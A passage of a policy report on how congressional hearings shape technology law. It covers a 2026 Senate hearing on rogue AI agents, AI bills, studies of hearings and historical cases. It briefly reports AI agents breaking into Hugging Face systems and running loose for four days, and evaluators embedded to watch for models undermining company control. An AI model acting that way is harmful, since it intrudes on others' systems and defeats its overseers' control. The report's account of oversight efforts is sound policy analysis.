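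Most other Republicans on the subcommittee talked about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Rick Scott of Florida made a similar argument. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, thought policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego, however, doubted that China's government, given its tight control of the internet, would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about transparency and incident reports, the subjects on which the two parties seemed closest.

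Altman did not attend. Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation. OpenAI replied that the invitation had come only the Friday before, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Both statements can be true, and five days is short notice for a chief executive. But private meetings, like Schumer's forums in 2023, leave no public transcript, and nobody from OpenAI was at the hearing to answer Kokotajlo's claim about the other swarms.

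Altman may also have had less need to attend because he and other executives had just dealt directly with the president. On September 29 they met privately with Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson, and several companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The document makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and lists controls and audits it should adopt. Trump called it "morally binding".

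This was the second voluntary pledge in a little over three years, after seven companies made a similar promise to President Biden in 2023. Like the requests at the hearing, it called for audits and testing. But Hobbhahn wanted the law to require testing, and the pledge creates no penalty for a company that stops. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted to make sure that such promises were not "just empty declarations".

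Hawley accused the companies of wanting to write the regulations themselves when they asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could coordinate a slowdown. His objection is strong because an agreement among the leading companies to slow down could also protect them from competitors. But without an exemption or a government order, companies that agreed on limits might be breaking the law.

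Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubted that existing law covered rogue agents. Hawley and the White House therefore both wanted the courts to discipline AI companies, but only Hawley wanted Congress to change what the courts could do. In an early test, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law the day before the hearing, seeking an order to keep its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

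### Who got the evaluators in

Within seven weeks of the hearing, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced something close to the embedded evaluations Hobbhahn had requested. Anthropic gives six METR staff members access like that of employees, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15. It may require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo and two other groups, under which it can ask for redactions and delays. Apollo's agreement puts six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models are undermining the company's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

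Judging by the dates, the testimony probably did not bring this about. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on the day of the hearing, records that companies had committed to such access earlier in September. Apollo had spent the previous couple of months preparing for the role, according to a post published the day before, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

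Amodei's September call is the best direct explanation. In it, he made embedded evaluators the first step in slowing down, and Anthropic, the company he runs, was the first to announce them. The incidents explain why the idea looked urgent. Outside testers had usually examined a finished model shortly before release, and Apollo points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face agents, which caused trouble much earlier in development.

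Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, probably had some effect too. His warning drew a surge of public attention in the same month as the commitments, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other events that month. Coxon's complaint was about the companies' conduct as a whole, and a few outside evaluators do not resolve it.

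Earlier witnesses may deserve a little credit for the idea of outside scrutiny. Altman asked for independent audits in 2023 and Toner did the same in 2024, so the request was familiar by the time AI companies had a reason to accept it. None of this created the legal requirement Hobbhahn asked for. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is a four-month pilot that OpenAI can decline to renew.

### What the bills would do

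A bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". The term covers loss of control, use of a system by foreign adversaries, and serious damage to civil liberties or the labor market. Developers would have to take part in the testing before releasing a system. The program is narrower than the licensing body in the two senators' 2023 framework, though it would have a similar effect on a company that refused to take part.

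Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants the government to do the testing. The committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* describes her proposal to use federal agencies and the National Laboratories, most of which belong to the Department of Energy. The two plans could probably be combined. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in early October she released a framework on what she called catastrophic risks, the same day a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier to sue developers.

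**Incident reports and emergency powers.** The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a leading developer to shut down or slow a dangerous model, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies would also have to report incidents. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $20 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. A single fine of that size would mean little to the largest companies.

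A shutdown order is useful only if officials learn of the problem in time, and the Hugging Face agents were loose for four days. The reporting rule is therefore at least as important as the power to order a shutdown. Kennedy's proposal would address a different weakness by requiring developers to build the shutdown mechanism in advance.

Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. These proposals were closer to the licensing Altman suggested in 2023 than anything the companies had supported since. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called them "regulatory capture", which Altman had also been suspected of in 2023.

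**Liability.** The AI LEAD Act and the Hawley–Murphy bill would both work through the courts after something had gone wrong. Kokotajlo worried that companies racing toward automated research might not notice a failure until it was too late, and lawsuits do little about that. But a liability law has a political advantage because the White House already says it wants to rely on lawsuits.

Any of these bills could become the vehicle for a deal in which companies accept federal rules and states lose the power to write their own. The White House and the companies have wanted preemption of state laws since 2025. The 99–1 vote suggests that senators will not accept it without something substantial in return.

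### The select committee and the state of the bills

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. The Associated Press reported on November 20 that Senate Democrats were debating how to put limits on AI quickly once they had the majority (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). One proposal was a select committee, which a chamber sets up for a particular subject with members drawn from other committees.

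A select committee could ease the split in jurisdiction that has slowed AI bills, depending on its powers. In 2002 a House select committee combined other committees' recommendations into the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security, and the House passed it that July, within weeks of forming the committee. The House's select committee on climate change, which sat from 2019 to 2022, could hold hearings and publish recommendations but could not send a bill to the floor.

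Existing committees have reason to resist a new AI committee that could write legislation. Senator Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee and already has a framework, and a new committee would need months to hire staff and settle its rules. A committee that could only investigate would be easier to create, and it could compel executives to testify if the Senate gave it subpoena power. But it would add another place to hold hearings on AI and could not advance a bill.

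The president can veto any bill the Democrats choose to pass. None of the proposals below had become law by December 5, 2026, and the bills among them will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Approach | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin, Hawley | Product liability for AI systems | Introduced September 2025; not enacted |
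| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Required federal testing | Introduced September 2025; not enacted |
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | No companion chatbots for minors | Introduced October 2025; not enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Emergency shutdown orders and incident reports | Introduced July 2026; not enacted |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Representative Greg Casar | Ban on superintelligence | Introduced September 2026; not enacted |
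| Shutdown-mechanism bill | Kennedy | Shutdown mechanism built in by developers | Introduction planned for September 16, 2026; not enacted |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Murphy | Liability for reckless design or use | Announced September 29, 2026; reports differ on whether the sponsors had introduced it by October 1; not enacted |
| Catastrophic-risk framework | Cantwell | Broad plan for catastrophic AI risks | Framework released in early October 2026; not enacted |

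## What studies of thousands of hearings find

Most congressional hearings are routine, and ones like Frances Haugen's on Facebook or the September 2026 session on rogue AI agents are rare. Between 1960 and 2018, congressional committees held more than 74,000 hearings and heard from about 755,000 witnesses. Political scientists have used records of these hearings to look for patterns that a single hearing cannot show, such as which witnesses committees prefer and whether agencies behave differently after a hearing.

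### Whom committees invite

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) uses the largest collection of hearing records, taken from a commercial database. It sorts witnesses into 18 types by the organization each one represented. Federal agency officials made up a quarter of witnesses, state and local governments 11 percent, corporations 9 percent, think tanks and universities 8 percent, and labor unions 2 percent.

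Congressional committees hear from far fewer witnesses than they once did. House committees heard 29,665 witnesses in 1977 and 1978, and by the end of the period Congress was hearing about a fifth as many as at the peak. Likely causes include a 1995 reform that cut the number of subcommittees and a shift of power from committee chairs to party leaders. The latest counts are somewhat low because Congress had not yet released all its recent hearings.

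To find out which witnesses supply analysis, the three authors measured how often each witness in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 used words associated with reasoning and seeking information. Agency officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups lowest. The gap was small, about 32 extra words in testimony averaging 1,923. Word counts also don't show whether a witness was right. Matthew Raine, who told senators in 2025 about his son's conversations with ChatGPT, would probably score low, although he had evidence that no agency had.

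Witness lists also depend on whether the chair has a bill to promote. House hearings on a specific bill had more witnesses, drawn from a wider range of groups, and a larger share came from unions, trade associations and membership organizations. Hearings without a bill relied more on agency officials, researchers and corporations. Ban and colleagues explain that a chair without a bill wants to learn about the subject, while a chair with one needs to know who will support or oppose it. Ted Cruz's 2016 hearing on AI fits this pattern, with no bill and no witness from a union or trade association.

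Party control also affects which witnesses are invited. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of witnesses who were agency officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, mostly on subjects that the president had stressed in State of the Union addresses. The share from think tanks and universities rose by two points, from an average of 9.3 percent. Some researchers were therefore invited because the majority distrusted the president's officials.

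Committees also need help finding experts. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on emerging technologies, and in 1995 a new Republican majority ended the office's funding. Two House committees, Science and Energy and Commerce, had relied on the office heavily. Before 1995, the share of their witnesses from think tanks and universities had followed the same trend as other committees'. Afterward it fell by about a quarter compared with the others, seemingly because the two committees had lost the people who knew which experts to call.

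That comparison covers only two committees. Republicans cut the staff of every committee in the same year, and the two may have changed for reasons specific to each, such as the preferences of their new chairs.

### Academics and unfamiliar problems

Professors from major research universities appear at only 21 percent of hearings. Dye argues in the working paper *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty* that they have an advantage when a problem is new to Congress. Think tanks and agencies have to show that policymakers use their work, so they concentrate on subjects that already have political attention. Peer review rewards originality, so a professor can spend years on a problem before any politician cares about it.

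To test this, Dye needed a way to measure how new a subject was. He compared the summary of each hearing from 1969 to 2021 with summaries of earlier hearings on the same broad topic, using three measures:

- The number of words that had never appeared before. The first financial hearing to mention "blockchain" would score a point for it.
- How often the summary's words had appeared in the past, on average. Frequent words suggest an established subject.
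- The distance in meaning from hearings of the previous ten years, calculated by a language model. This keeps a change of label, such as from "global warming" to "climate change", from looking like a new problem.

By all three measures, academics made up a larger share of witnesses when the subject was less familiar. For science and technology hearings before the House Science Committee, Dye predicted that their share would be about six percentage points higher when the subject was fairly unfamiliar than when it was fairly familiar. The difference would be smaller in a committee that seldom calls professors. The shares of think tanks and federal agencies fell as subjects became less familiar, so committees were not calling more experts of every kind.

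One weakness is that the summaries describe what people said at the hearing. Professors tend to use technical terms, so their presence could make a hearing's subject look newer than it was. Being invited to testify also doesn't mean having influence. If academics are invited mostly when a subject is new, they will often testify before there is a bill for them to improve.

### Tracing testimony into statutes

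Much of the older evidence that testimony affects laws comes from case studies and interviews. Ban and colleagues cite Paul Burstein's work on employment discrimination as showing that information from hearings affected legislation. In interviews by the political scientist Christine DeGregorio, many senior committee staff said that legislators might use testimony to decide whether to pursue a policy. But staff who organize hearings have some reason to think them useful.

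Lerner (2017), in *Using Ideas As My Maps*, a dissertation at Duke University, looked for more direct evidence by checking whether words spoken at hearings later appeared in bills. He used software designed to catch student plagiarism, and the method has three steps:

1. Divide the hearing transcripts into separate speeches and the bill into sections.
2. Compare every speech with every section, and record a match wherever the two share at least five words in a row, allowing for small differences.
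3. Remove matches that carry no idea, such as the name of an agency, the title of an older law or a common turn of phrase.

Lerner's own example concerns credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default. A speaker suggested a three-digit rating, with each digit giving the chance of default under a different level of economic stress. The speech and the bill both contain the words "the third digit represents the default probability under extreme market stress", a match of 11 consecutive words, well over the minimum. The speaker also mentioned "a 50 percent asset price drop", and the bill has "a 50 percent decline in asset value". These phrases express the same idea but share only three consecutive words, so the software would not count them, and the method misses ideas that drafters put into their own words.

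A larger problem is that the speaker in this example could work on the bill himself. He was Bill Foster, then a Democratic congressman from Illinois, whom Lerner lists as a member of a credit-reporting task force. Members of Congress gave nearly 40 percent of the speeches Lerner collected on this law, the Dodd-Frank Act, so a match may show a legislator repeating himself.

Lerner applied the method to four major finance laws:

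| Law | Main purpose | Speeches at hearings | Speeches with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley, 1999 | Let banks, securities firms and insurers combine | 244 | 40 (16%) |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 | Tighten corporate accounting | 838 | 70 (8%) |
| Troubled Asset Relief Program, 2008 | Buy bad assets from banks | 2,076 | 49 (2%) |
| Dodd-Frank, 2010 | Overhaul financial regulation | 7,353 | 500 (7%) |

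The software found no match for more than nine in ten speeches. The bank rescue had the lowest match rate, which Lerner attributes to its fairly simple task of giving the Treasury money to spend. Speeches on complicated subjects, such as oversight of the Federal Reserve, were much more likely to match. In the Dodd-Frank hearings, the odds of a match were about two-thirds higher for academics than for other speakers after Lerner adjusted for topic, while campaign donors had no clear advantage.

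Lerner infers that members borrow from experts when a subject is beyond them, and academics may be more credible because they have less to gain. But specialists share a technical vocabulary, so two people writing independently about bank supervision are more likely to use the same five words than two people writing about fairness. A witness may also be quoting the bill, since most of the hearings Lerner studied came after the House introduced Dodd-Frank in December 2009. He acknowledges that his method cannot find where an idea began.

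His counts of matching passages are less useful than his counts of speeches. Dodd-Frank has 158,113 matches, more than 300 for each speech with at least one, so they cannot all be separate ideas. All four bills became law, so the results cannot show whether testimony helps a bill pass.

### Whether oversight changes agencies

Hearings have a better-documented effect on federal agencies. In 2000 the public learned that failures of Firestone tires had caused more than 100 deaths, and Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build a system for collecting data on defects. The agency was slow to do it, and members sharply criticized its administrator at a House hearing in February 2002. The agency finished the first phase nine months later. It might have finished by then anyway, so this case alone cannot show what effect the hearing had.

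Feinstein (2017), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, collected 14,431 "infractions", meaning agency failures that Congress might plausibly have investigated, from inspectors general's reports, lists of management problems by Congress's audit agency, and newspaper editorials. For each one he recorded whether a committee held a hearing within a year and whether the problem recurred the following year. Problems that got a hearing were 18.5 percent less likely to recur than otherwise similar problems that did not.

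Agencies committed an average of 656 infractions a year, and 239 of those continued or recurred. Feinstein estimates that hearings kept another 47 a year from continuing or recurring. That effect is modest compared with the 239, but large for a procedure that changes no law by itself.

Committees do not choose subjects at random, however. Feinstein found that hearings were more likely when a committee's political views were close to those of its full chamber and when the chamber disagreed with the agency. He thinks agencies respond to hearings because they fear that legislation will follow, a fear that is most realistic under those conditions. But an agency in that position might have reformed even without a hearing, because it could see that Congress was hostile. Matching similar cases cannot rule this out, because it removes only the differences that a researcher has recorded.

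Other biases could go either way. Committees may prefer problems that an agency can fix quickly, which would make hearings look more effective than they are, or they may pick the most stubborn failures, which would hide some of the effect. The measure of recurrence could also be biased in either direction, because an editorial writer who watched a hearing might return to the subject or consider it settled.

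### Whether hearings gather less information

Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020), in *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, ask whether hearings have become worse at informing Congress. They used published summaries to code 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010, more than a third of all hearings in those years. One measure was whether a hearing focused on a problem, on how an agency was carrying out an existing policy, or on a proposed solution. They also coded a hearing as "positional" if it presented one side and "exploratory" if it presented more than one side or neutral analysis. A single dissenting witness was enough to make a hearing exploratory.

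The number of witnesses per hearing fell in 16 of the 19 subjects tracked. Committees spent a smaller share of their hearings on proposed solutions in 12 subjects, and hearings became more one-sided in five. Hearings on science and technology changed differently from those on most other subjects.

| | All subjects, average | Science and technology, average | Science and technology, change over time |
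|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses per hearing | 11 | 8 | No clear change |
| Hearings on a proposed solution | 44% | 31% | Down 4 points per two-year Congress, the largest fall |
| Exploratory hearings | 69% | 71% | Up about 2 points per Congress |

Committees therefore heard a wider range of views on science while spending less time on what to do about it. The size of this trend is uncertain. A fall of four points per Congress would total 76 points over the whole period, and the estimate is based on only 309 hearings, about 15 per Congress. Still, the trend fits how Congress has often handled new technologies, holding well-informed discussions without a bill under consideration.

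Lewallen and colleagues recognize that a shift away from solutions can be reasonable, since committees also need to find new problems and supervise agencies. They worry more about hearings that have both fewer witnesses and fewer views. They describe a 2015 Senate hearing on a human trafficking bill at which four senators and four advocates all supported the bill and none discussed its text in much detail. The bill contained a limit on abortion funding that Democrats noticed only when it was about to reach the floor, and that a skeptical witness might have found earlier. The resulting fight delayed the vote on an attorney general, and the Senate eventually passed the bill 99 to 0.

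A summary can miss a lot, including whether members listened, and the data stop in 2010. Feinstein's figures also complicate the picture of decline. He counts a median of 221 critical hearings on agencies a year in the House and 82 in the Senate in recent Congresses, well above the numbers a generation earlier.

### Why hold a hearing with a predictable outcome

Committee chairs choose most of the witnesses and usually know what they will say, so it is not obvious why committees spend staff time on hearings. In 2000, Daniel Diermeier and Timothy Feddersen proposed a formal model in which a hearing is a signal to the rest of the chamber, which knows less about the subject than the committee does and suspects it of promoting its own interests.

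A simple example with invented numbers shows the reasoning:

1. A committee would gain 10 points if the chamber passed its bill. A hearing costs 3 points in time and effort, and the chamber will not pass the bill without one.
2. If the bill is sound, there is a 10 percent chance that the hearing will turn up something that kills it. The committee can expect to gain 9 points and pay 3, so it holds the hearing.
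3. If the bill is bad, the chance of a damaging discovery is 80 percent. The committee can expect to gain only 2 points and pay 3, so it does not bother.
4. The other members understand these incentives. When they see the committee hold a hearing, they conclude that it has confidence in the bill, even if the testimony tells them nothing new.

This depends on hearings being burdensome and risky for the chair. If television coverage is worth 5 points to the chair, a chair with a bad bill comes out 4 points ahead. Chairs then hold hearings whether their bills are good or bad, and other members learn nothing from the fact that a hearing took place. Choosing only friendly witnesses has a similar effect because it removes the risk of a damaging discovery.

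Hearings with famous technology executives get a lot of coverage, so they are probably weak signals of this kind. A senator deciding how to vote on an AI bill would learn more from a technical hearing with hostile witnesses that few people watched.

### Applying the averages to new technologies

Science and technology hearings made up 1.4 percent of those that Lewallen and colleagues coded, and most were probably not about anything as unfamiliar as recombinant DNA was in 1975. Ban and colleagues' records stop two years after the first AI hearing, and Dye's stop in 2021. Leach's study of six AI hearings is much more directly relevant, but its 21 witnesses are too few for reliable averages.

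Dye's results are the most useful for a new technology because they concern unfamiliar subjects. They predict that professors will make up a smaller share of witnesses as other organizations build up expertise. The AI hearings are consistent with that. Two of the three witnesses at the July 2023 Senate hearing were university computer scientists. At the September 2026 hearing on rogue agents, the only professor among the five witnesses taught law, and most of the technical evidence came from specialist testers at METR and Apollo Research. Two hearings cannot confirm a trend, and different chairs chose the witnesses.

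Feinstein's 18.5 percent estimate is harder to apply to emerging technologies. An agency can repeat a failure only if it already has a duty, and officials may still be arguing over who is responsible for a new technology, as they were over recombinant DNA in 1977. Agencies, unlike companies, also depend on Congress for their budgets, so the estimate can't be used to predict whether OpenAI or Meta would change its behavior after a hearing.

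These studies also do not estimate the odds that a hearing on a new technology will lead to a law. That would require many comparable hearings, including many that produced no law, and a way to account for shocks such as the WorldCom fraud or the Hugging Face break-in. There have been too few such technologies, and the shocks have differed too much, for an average to be very informative.

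## What separates the hearings that led to law from those that did not

The statistical studies don't estimate how likely a hearing on a new technology is to lead to law, so this section compares the eight cases directly. The table divides them into 23 episodes, ordered by the date of the first major hearing. The result listed for each episode is what followed the hearing, whether or not the hearing caused it, and the years are counted from the hearing to that result.

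| Episode | First major hearing | What witnesses asked for | Result | Years | Bill that carried any statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | April 1975 | NIH director: extend the guidelines to companies | Executive action | 1.2 | None |
| Genetic discrimination | October 1982 | Geneticists, patients: stop insurers and employers using genetic data | Statute | 25.6 | Its own |
| Gene therapy | November 1982 | Ethics commission: public review of trials | Executive action; new commission | Under 3 | Health research law, for the commission |
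| Engineered organisms outdoors | June 1983 | Ecologists: expert review before release | Executive action | 3.0 | None |
| Clipper chip | May 1993 | Cryptographers: no key escrow | Executive action (partial retreat) | 1.2 | None |
| Wiretaps | March 1994 | FBI: make carriers able to deliver calls | Statute | 0.6 | Its own |
| Encryption exports | September 1996 | Software companies: lift the limits | Executive action | 3.3 | None |
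| Human cloning | Early 1997 | Ian Wilmut: spare research from any ban | Executive action | About 1 | None |
| Children's data | July 1998 | FTC: require parental consent | Statute | 0.3 | Omnibus spending act |
| Police access to encrypted data | April 2015 | Police: readable data under a warrant; researchers: no such rule | Nothing | None after 11.6 | None |
| Embryo editing | June 2015 | Jennifer Doudna: allow laboratory work, delay clinical use | Statute (rider) | 0.5 | Spending law |
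| AI research and defense | November 2016 | OpenAI: research money, better measurement | New commission, then statute | 4.1 | Annual defense acts |
| Online sex trafficking | January 2017 | Victim's mother, state prosecutor: amend Section 230 | Statute | 1.3 | Its own |
| Online political ads | October 2017 | Companies: offered to help, endorsed no bill | Self-regulation | 0.6 | None |
| Data privacy | April 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg: accepted some regulation, proposed no bill | Executive action (FTC penalty) | 1.3 | None |
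| Platforms' market power | July 2020 | Small firms, academics: limits on platforms | Statute (merger fees, state lawsuits) | 2.4 | Year-end spending law |
| Teenagers on social media | September 2021 | Frances Haugen: data access, liability for ranking, a regulator | Nothing | None after 5.2 | None |
| TikTok | March 2023 | TikTok: accept its data plan; officials: end Chinese ownership | Statute | 1.1 | Foreign-aid package |
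| Frontier AI | May 2023 | Sam Altman and others: licenses, audits, tests | Executive action | 0.5 | None |
| Intimate images | June 2024 | Victim and her mother: make publication a crime, force removal | Statute | 0.9 | Its own |
| State AI laws | May 2025 | Altman: one light federal framework | Executive action | 0.6 | None |
| Chatbots and minors | September 2025 | Parents: safeguards, tests, a right to sue | Self-regulation | 0.1 | None |
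| AI agents | September 2026 | Outside testers, a law professor: embedded evaluators, strict liability | Self-regulation | 0.1 | None |

Nine episodes ended in a statute, five of them within about 13 months. Another nine ended in executive action, three in self-regulation and two in nothing.

### Six explanations

Most of the laws that bind companies demand one definite thing. Websites aimed at young children must get a parent's consent, platforms must remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours, and ByteDance had to sell one app. Bills that would have changed how a whole industry works, such as the 2022 privacy bill, failed. But some narrow bills also failed. The Honest Ads Act would have extended a disclosure rule for broadcasters to websites, the 2007 cloning bill would have banned only a practice that almost nobody defended, and the bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent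 would have barely affected companies. A narrow duty seems close to necessary for a law that binds companies, but it is far from enough to get one passed.

Victims or their relatives spoke in support of three of the nine statutes, those on sex trafficking, intimate images and genetic discrimination. None did so for the merger fees, the AI research act or the wiretap law. Some of the most painful testimony has so far led to no statute, including Kristin Bride's about her son in 2023 and Matthew Raine's and Megan Garcia's about their sons in 2025. Victims' testimony seems to help a bill most when the remedy costs companies little.

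Agreement among experts has seldom been enough to produce a law. Geneticists spent more than a decade asking Congress to stop genetic discrimination before the House voted, and Congress never banned the cloning of babies, though scientists opposed it almost unanimously. Congress did pass FOSTA, despite warnings from a law professor who turned out to be partly right. Expert agreement has been more effective at blocking proposals. Security researchers almost unanimously opposed guaranteed police access to encrypted messages, and Congress has never required it. A bill must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, while its opponents need to stop it at only one stage, so the same degree of agreement is more effective in opposition.

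Industry accepted FOSTA and the TAKE IT DOWN Act before Congress passed them, and Congress authorized $500 million to ease the wiretap law's burden on telephone companies. The TikTok law is a counterexample, since the app's owner fought it all the way to the Supreme Court. Industry support has also often failed to produce a law. Congress did not enact the licensing that Altman asked for in 2023 or the permanent AI Safety Institute that more than 60 companies and organizations backed in 2024.

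Some companies endorse bills that would hardly affect them. Fung's early 2024 CNN article, *Congress hasn’t been able to make social media safer. Here’s why*, gives the example of Microsoft's support for the Kids Online Safety Act. Microsoft owns LinkedIn but has little other stake in social media, so the bill would have burdened rivals such as Google far more. Opposition is easier to take at face value. Fung reports that in 2022 industry groups spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising against a bill to change app stores. The bill cleared a committee but never reached the Senate floor.

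Congress has less reason to pass a law when an agency can already act. NIH could attach rules to its grants, the FDA could claim authority over cloning, and the Commerce Department could rewrite export rules on its own. The TikTok law fits this pattern, because Congress passed it after judges had blocked a president's attempt to ban the app by order. FOSTA does not, since prosecutors seized Backpage under older laws before the president had signed it. Agencies that ask for new powers sometimes get them. The FBI got its wiretap law in 1994 and the FTC its children's privacy law in 1998. But Congress did not pass the law that NIH's director asked for in 1977 or the general privacy law that the FTC asked for in 2000.

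Five of the nine statutes became law as part of a larger bill that Congress was anxious to pass, and the other four passed on their own. Congress drops many measures from must-pass bills. Negotiators left the AI Safety Institute out of the defense act in 2024, and the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws from the 2025 tax bill by 99 votes to 1. Negotiators tend to accept small measures and those that a leader wants.

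### National security and floor time

Security arguments helped pass the TikTok law, the AI provisions in the defense acts and the 2025 restrictions on Chinese biotechnology firms. Officials also used them to argue for key escrow and tight export limits in the 1990s, and for access to phones after the San Bernardino attack, but did not prevail. Their opponents also argued from security, saying that weaker encryption would help thieves and foreign spies. At the September 2026 hearing on AI agents, senators cited China as a reason to go easy on American companies. Security arguments seem to succeed when they support funding for agencies or restrictions on foreign firms, and to be much weaker when the burden would fall on American companies.

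Some bills with broad support failed because congressional leaders control which bills get a floor vote. House leaders never brought the 2022 privacy bill or the 2024 Kids Online Safety Act to the floor, although both had passed earlier votes by wide margins. According to Fung, Chuck Schumer had said as Senate majority leader that he would allow votes only on bills with 60 firm supporters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, told Fung that senators often hold up a rival's bill until their own moves.

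Congressional leaders often refuse to schedule a vote because they expect a bill to fail, so the refusal explains why the bill never reached the floor but not why it lacked support. Divisive bills can also fail after getting floor time, as the 1998 cloning ban did.

### Few cases, and causes that arrive together

Twenty-three episodes are too few to separate eight explanations. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had a narrow duty, a sympathetic victim, an influential senator as sponsor, and support from companies and the first lady, and nobody can say which of these were unnecessary. The sample is also biased toward episodes that people remember, so the table omits technologies that Congress dealt with quietly and hearings that everyone has forgotten. The rows are not independent either, since many of the same members and companies recur. The time each law took also depends on where the count starts. The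 genetic discrimination law took 12 and a half years counting from Louise Slaughter's first bill in 1995, about half the figure in the table.

Comparing similar requests that had different outcomes is more informative than looking at the totals. On genetic discrimination, the witnesses and business objections were much the same before and after the 2006 elections, but the House voted only under its new majority, which is good evidence that leaders mattered in that case.

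In another pair of cases, the FTC asked Congress for a children's privacy law in 1998 and a general privacy law in 2000, and only the narrower request succeeded. The comparison cannot distinguish the effect of a bill's breadth from the effect of the opposition that breadth provokes.

### What testimony did

Whether a law passed is a crude measure of a hearing, because testimony did at least five different jobs in these cases.

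Haugen, the parents who testified about chatbots, and Albert Gore's witnesses in the 1980s put subjects on the agenda, but witnesses seldom did this alone. Newspapers or lawsuits had usually drawn attention to the subjects first.

Testimony supplied the wording of laws less often than one might expect. The clearest cases of borrowed language came from organizations that wrote drafts and stayed in touch with congressional staff. The FTC gave Congress a model for the children's privacy law, and the AI commission delivered proposed statutory wording months before its members appeared at a hearing. Witnesses who testified for five minutes without offering a draft rarely influenced the wording as much.

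Experts had the most success when they opposed legislation. Biologists helped block Edward Kennedy's DNA commission in 1977 and the broad cloning ban in 1998, and *Keys Under Doormats* gave Congress reasons to leave encryption alone. Much of this happened in letters and private meetings, and the hearings were the public part of a larger effort.

A hearing also creates a record that agencies and courts can use later. The government's defense of the TikTok law in the Supreme Court rested partly on a House committee's public report. Eighteen years after Adlai Stevenson III's 1977 hearing on the rat insulin experiments, a judge used its record in a patent case.

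Finally, the prospect of testifying pushed companies to regulate themselves, as it did with Facebook's and Twitter's advertising archives.

### Atomic energy, 1945–46

Two episodes outside the eight cases show more clearly than most of the cases how hearings can block a bill or lead to self-regulation. In July 1945, shortly before the atomic bombings of Japan, a committee set up by the secretary of war drafted a bill that would have let military officers help run a powerful atomic energy commission. President Truman urged Congress to pass it on October 3, 1945. Andrew May, the bill's House sponsor and chairman of the Military Affairs Committee, allowed only one day of hearings, on October 9. The witnesses were close to the military and included General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project.

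According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, other scientists who had worked on the bomb called the one-day hearing a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", lobbied members in Washington, and founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. They objected to military control in peacetime and to heavy penalties for sharing information, including fines of up to $100,000. May gave them a second day, October 18, when the physicists Leo Szilard and H. L. Anderson testified. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that the House committee had begun to overhaul the bill after a flood of protests. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg used a procedural move to delay it, and Truman withdrew his support.

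The Senate then set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. It met almost daily for five months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. McMahon introduced a substitute bill on December 20, according to the Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project. The Senate passed it on June 1, 1946, the House on July 20, and Truman signed it on August 1. The law gave control to five full-time civilian commissioners. Congress added a committee to represent the military, which Groves still thought had too small a role.

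The scientists have a strong claim to credit for the outcome. They asked for something specific before the decision, and the president had opposed their position. Expert agreement cannot explain the result, because J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had all found the original bill acceptable. Public support also helped, and groups from the League of Women Voters to the Farm Bureau backed civilian control.

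Conditions were also unusually favorable. The government owned the entire atomic industry, so no company stood to lose from the law, and somebody had to take over from the wartime organization. One committee could both study the subject and write the bill, which no committee has been able to do for AI. The scientists got much less of what they wanted abroad, where an American plan for international control of atomic energy had failed by early 1947.

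### Video games, 1993–94

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent video games. Lieberman had seen *Mortal Kombat*, in which players could tear opponents apart, and *Night Trap*, in which the player tries to trap vampires who attack young women. He said he would have liked to ban violent games but expected the First Amendment to forbid it, so he proposed a law to create a rating system.

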